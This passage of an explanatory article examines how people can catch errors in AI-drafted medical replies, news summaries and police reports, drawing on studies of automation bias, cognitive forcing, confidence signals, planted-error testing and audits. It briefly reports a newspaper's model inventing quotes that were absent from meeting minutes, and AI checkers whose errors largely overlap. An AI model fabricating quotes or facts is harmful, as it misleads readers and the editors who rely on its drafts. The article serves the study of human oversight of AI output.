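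Nobody in these newsrooms had timed the work, and Trattner discloses that VG's owner and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre that Trattner directs. The check may also be easy because summarising a finished story produces few errors, and Trattner can't separate that effect from the effect of the reporter's knowledge. Even reporters who know the story can miss errors, as when *Sacramento Bee* reporters checked an AI rewrite of their own story and missed the conflated accounts.

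For Anna, this remedy would mean sending the draft to the rheumatologist who prescribed her methotrexate, instead of whichever doctor is covering the inbox. The rheumatologist is more likely to remember the dose. But if the rheumatologist is away until Monday, Anna may take trimethoprim all weekend.

### Make each claim quick to check

Software can help an editor who doesn't know the facts by linking each claim in a draft to the line of the chart or transcript it came from. For example, clicking "once a day" in a draft reply might open a prescription that says "once a week."

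Links should help because they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats reliance on AI as a trade-off between benefits and drawbacks, with mental effort as the main drawback. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Anna's doctor would therefore get little help from a paragraph on why methotrexate suits rheumatoid arthritis, but a link to the prescription might help a lot.

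Lijo's model of a worker who checks a draft only while it is worth her time gives an idea of how much links could help. If links cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to one, she stops when the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.17%, instead of 0.85%. When 1% of drafts are wrong, she checks for about 1.8 minutes instead of 0.8, because each minute is more likely to reveal an error, and she catches 83% of the errors instead of 15%.

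This assumes that the links are right. A model can link a claim to a passage that doesn't support it, and an editor who sees a link after every sentence may take the links themselves as proof. Links also don't reveal omissions, because they are attached only to sentences that are in the draft. To find omissions, software has to check the source against the draft, for example by listing everything Anna mentioned in her message and marking whatever the draft doesn't address.

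Fixed rules can find some omissions without relying on a model's judgement. A table of drug interactions would flag methotrexate with trimethoprim every time, provided the software searches for drug names in Anna's message as well as her chart, which may not list the walk-in clinic's prescription. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which tested AI checkers on planted errors, also recommends rule-based checks for missing clinical steps. It recommends giving AI checkers the actual responses from the health record system along with the answer they are judging.

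Fjell-Ljom, a small Norwegian newspaper that Trattner also contacted, found that its model added quotes when summarizing meeting minutes that contained none. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026), an opinion piece by two of the newspaper's editors, reports that the problem shrank after they added a step in which the model checks the quotes in its own answer, but it gives no counts. Ordinary software could check quotes more reliably by searching the minutes for the exact words, and the newspaper says it prefers fixed rules wherever they are enough.

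### Get the editor's own answer first

Facts help only if the editor stops to use them. A cognitive forcing function makes people stop and think before they can accept an AI's answer. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

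In some conditions, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, they saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer (which they could then revise), waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button, depending on the condition. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
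| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better. But the averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to about 67%, which is why the overall figures are so close. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

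*AI Watchdog* cites a later, less encouraging study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The methods did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied something closer to ordinary editing. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted flaw, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step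 failed, and some had to do both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest flaws, and significantly fewer than those who considered what might fail. But no group did significantly better than the people who clicked "Proceed". After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise. These results are poor evidence for adding such questions to an email program, although the paper's summary is more positive.

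Participants in that experiment saw the questions only after they had read and rated the draft. Answering questions before seeing the draft gives the editor something to compare it with. The software could hide the draft reply to Anna until her doctor has typed a few words about what it must cover, such as "weekly dose, trimethoprim warning". If the draft left out the warning, the doctor could easily spot the omission by checking her list. Maria could write down her view of the standardized test before her assistant suggests anything, and reread what she wrote before she signs.

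Some indirect evidence suggests that people's unaided judgement is worth collecting. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gathered judgements from 416 people on nearly 4,000 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Working without help, groups of three were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Groups who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right on only 20.6%. They did 7.3 points better than the unaided groups on the questions Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect.

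Offering people a choice of answers may not help them spot a bad one. On two of the datasets, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a similar result from an experiment with 101 radiologists. They gained most from AI advice that explained its reasoning step by step, and they were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came as a list of possible diagnoses. Giving Anna's doctor three drafts instead of one may therefore not protect Anna, especially if all three leave out the trimethoprim.

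Asking editors for their own answer before they see the draft takes time. For a short reply, typing the main points is already most of the work, so the doctor may reasonably question whether the draft is useful.

### Tell the editor which drafts to doubt

Editors could save effort if they knew which drafts needed careful checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who had run the earlier trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, tested a signal meant to show this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained a deliberate, clinically significant error in three of the cases.

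In the experiment, a control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers derived the rating and the colour by averaging the output of three models from different families. Reviewers then scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

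The group given the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the signal probably helped, but the benefit could be small.

That average combines cases with wrong advice and cases with correct advice, but only the cases with wrong advice measure error catching. If the signal made no difference when the advice was correct, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. The gain on wrong advice must have been larger if the signal made physicians doubt correct advice, and smaller if it encouraged them to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. We can't determine which of these happened from the overall score.

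The overall comparison also can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light. The light seems more likely to explain the difference, because general warnings and disclaimers had no detectable effect in the experiments on one-sided suggestions and political paragraphs. Unlike a general reminder, a red light shows the physician where to look.

A more serious doubt is that the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Other models may share a model's natural errors, and a shared error could get a green light. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* found that combining six AI checkers improved the score for telling wrong actions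 from right ones only slightly, from 0.81 with one checker to 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped.

VG's system uses a second model differently, to reject bad suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026 it rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. Nobody reports how many of those rejections were correct, or how many bad suggestions got through. If the filter works, the journalist sees fewer errors and may check less carefully for the rest. The filter is still clearly worth using, because she can't miss the errors it removes.

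### Protect the editor's time and authority

An editor who spots a problem still needs time to fix it. Suppose a customer-service agent has to answer an email every five minutes, and rejecting a bad draft and writing a new reply takes eight. Each rejection puts her three minutes behind. She will soon learn to reject only the worst drafts, even if her manager tells her to reject any that are wrong.

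*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people with volume targets should not face career penalties for overriding the system. For the agent, this could mean leaving rejected drafts out of her hourly count. She would answer fewer emails, and a few agents may reject good drafts to get a break. Managers who measure only speed will see the slowdown but not the errors caught. Measuring only speed may be common. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI.

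*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong, which lets editors discover what they miss. The course in the first Qazi trial instead taught physicians to evaluate AI output, and many of them still accepted bad advice. Practicing on wrong cases seems sensible, but it is a design principle, not an experimental result.

### Plant errors and count what editors catch

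An organisation can't tell whether any of these changes works unless it measures the catch rate. It can do this during normal work by planting errors in a small share of real drafts. For example, the software might change "once a week" to "once a day" in a correct reply, then check whether the doctor fixes it. If she approves the reply without fixing it, the software blocks the message, shows her the error and restores the correct text.

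Suppose a hospital plants 100 errors and its doctors catch 60. The catch rate is 60%, but another 100 errors would give a slightly different figure by chance. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

*catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / number of seeded errors)*

The 95% confidence interval here is 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), so the true rate probably lies between roughly 50% and 70%. Halving the width of that interval would take 400 errors instead of 100.

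A hospital could realistically test its doctors with one hundred planted errors, but a single doctor couldn't be tested with that many. The UC Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months, so planting an error in one note in 75 would have yielded about one hundred. If a doctor received ten errors and caught six, the confidence interval for her catch rate would be roughly 31% to 83%, which is far too wide to judge her by.

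The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the doctors missed. If they corrected 30 real errors in the same period, and real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, a 60% catch rate means there were about 30/0.6 = 50 real errors and the doctors missed about 20. With a catch rate between 50% and 70%, they missed between 13 and 30.

Planting errors in AI drafts shows how well editors catch real errors only if the two kinds are similar. A hospital that plants only wrong doses won't learn whether its editors notice missing warnings, so it should delete sentences as well as change words. It should also count how often editors change text that was correct.

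Planting errors in drafts may also make editors more alert. If 1% of drafts contain a real error and the hospital plants one in another 2%, an editor encounters three times as many errors. She also finds out immediately when she misses a planted one. But if the software fails to stop a message with a planted error, a patient could receive a lethal instruction that the hospital wrote on purpose. For the most dangerous errors, a hospital would do better to use drafts that reply to invented patients.

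### Have a second person reread a sample

In an audit, a second reader checks a random sample of approved texts against the recording, chart or other source to find errors that nobody planted. This reader shouldn't see the first editor's changes beforehand, because seeing them may suggest that the rest of the text is correct.

Audits can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, including omissions, but they take much more time. Physicians at UC Davis needed a median of only 38 seconds to fill in a survey on a draft from their own visit, yet Taylor and colleagues report that most completed fewer than the 20 requested. The 31 physicians returned 356 of the 620 surveys (57%). An audit takes far longer than 38 seconds because a second reader who wasn't at the visit has to go through the recording, so a hospital can't expect doctors to fit audits in between patients.

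The hospital can use the software's records to help decide which notes to audit. A note that a doctor signed unchanged within seconds is a higher priority for audit than one she worked on for five minutes. The hospital should still audit some heavily edited notes, partly because edits can introduce errors and partly because doctors would otherwise learn that they can avoid audits by changing a few words. If it samples suspicious notes more heavily, it has to correct for this when estimating the overall error rate.

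### Saved drafts and minimum edits

An audit of the final text alone shows which errors remain. To count the errors the editor removed, the auditor also needs the AI's first draft, which many organisations have no reason to keep.

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police departments that use AI to write a report to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign a statement that they reviewed it. If a report says that a suspect reached for a weapon, a defence lawyer who obtains the draft can find out whether the officer or the model added that.

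Saving the AI draft gives officers a reason to read more carefully if they know that someone may compare it with the final version. That reason is weak if nobody ever asks for the draft, and saving it doesn't correct any errors by itself. Storage costs little. The bigger concerns are privacy, since a medical draft may contain false statements about a patient, and the risk that someone later mistakes the draft for the record.

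Some police software is designed to make officers read the draft before they submit it. Axon's Draft One, which writes reports from body-camera audio, leaves gaps in brackets for the officer to fill in or delete. Departments can also have it insert obvious errors that the officer must remove. The gaps work well where the missing fact matters, because the officer has to supply it. The inserted errors mainly test whether anyone skimmed the page, since an officer can delete one and still overlook a wrong street name two lines below.

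Other systems require a minimum amount of editing. Wikipedia's translation tool measures how much of a machine translation the user has left unchanged, and warns the user or blocks publication if the share is too high. This makes some sense for translation, because machine drafts often need work and a volunteer may be tempted to publish dozens of them unedited.

A doctor can satisfy a minimum-edit rule without fixing any errors, though. Suppose Anna's hospital requires doctors to change at least 20% of each reply. Her doctor can delete "Please don't hesitate to reach out with any further questions", which removes 10 of the 42 words, or 24%, and the reply passes with the lethal dose still in it. If the doctor changes only "day" to "week", the reply is much safer, but the software blocks it because only about 2% of the words have changed.

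Requiring a minimum edit rate also penalizes doctors for leaving a good draft alone. UC Davis physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, and a doctor who has to change a correct note will either waste time swapping synonyms or introduce a mistake. A hospital could reasonably use a low edit rate to choose notes for an audit, but a required minimum would soon make the rate useless for that purpose, because everyone would change just enough to pass.

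### When to do without the draft

A draft saves time only if checking and fixing it is faster than writing the text. At NYU, replies that started from a draft took a median of 24 seconds less than replies written from scratch, but a doctor can easily use up those 24 seconds by opening the medication list to check one claim. She also has to check any claims the draft adds to those she would have made herself.

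In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), reprinted by the Kansas Press Association, Georgia Tech cognitive engineer Karen Feigh calls this work the verification burden. Feigh compares checking AI output to supervising a fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. Feigh, quoted in Wilkins's *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026), also says that "you generally know when something you are creating is 'done'", but that a checker doesn't know whether an error exists or where it might be.

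Trattner cites a Workday survey of 3,200 employees at large companies, in which rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI saved. These figures are self-reported, and they still leave more than 60% of the saved time. The average also combines routine tasks with the harder ones that matter here. Someone may save an hour on routine emails and lose half of it reworking one report about a subject she doesn't know.

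Rejecting a draft and asking the model for another is an unreliable way to fix errors and can introduce new ones. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested different responses to errors by clinical AI systems that work through a case in steps. After a bare rejection, the system had resolved the original error by the next checkpoint in 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the source of the cases, compared with 24% when there was no intervention. After a structured correction, it had done so in 67% to 79%. But a new, potentially harmful problem followed 28% to 33% of the structured corrections, compared with 16% to 25% of the bare rejections. An editor who sends a draft back should therefore explain what is wrong with it, then read the whole new version, including the parts that were fine before.

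Giving the model a smaller job may work better. Bergens Tidende lets it summarise stories but not write them. VG (2026) describes Buddy Reader, a tool that helps reporters cut repetition and simplify language in their own drafts. VG's account doesn't measure errors, but in both newsrooms a person works out what the story should say before the model works on it.

Anna's hospital could let the model draft replies about appointments and parking, but give doctors no draft when a message involves medicines. It would need to sort messages cautiously, because patients often mention a drug in passing. A simple search for drug names would have found methotrexate and trimethoprim in Anna's message, and her doctor would then have written the reply from her message, without a draft.
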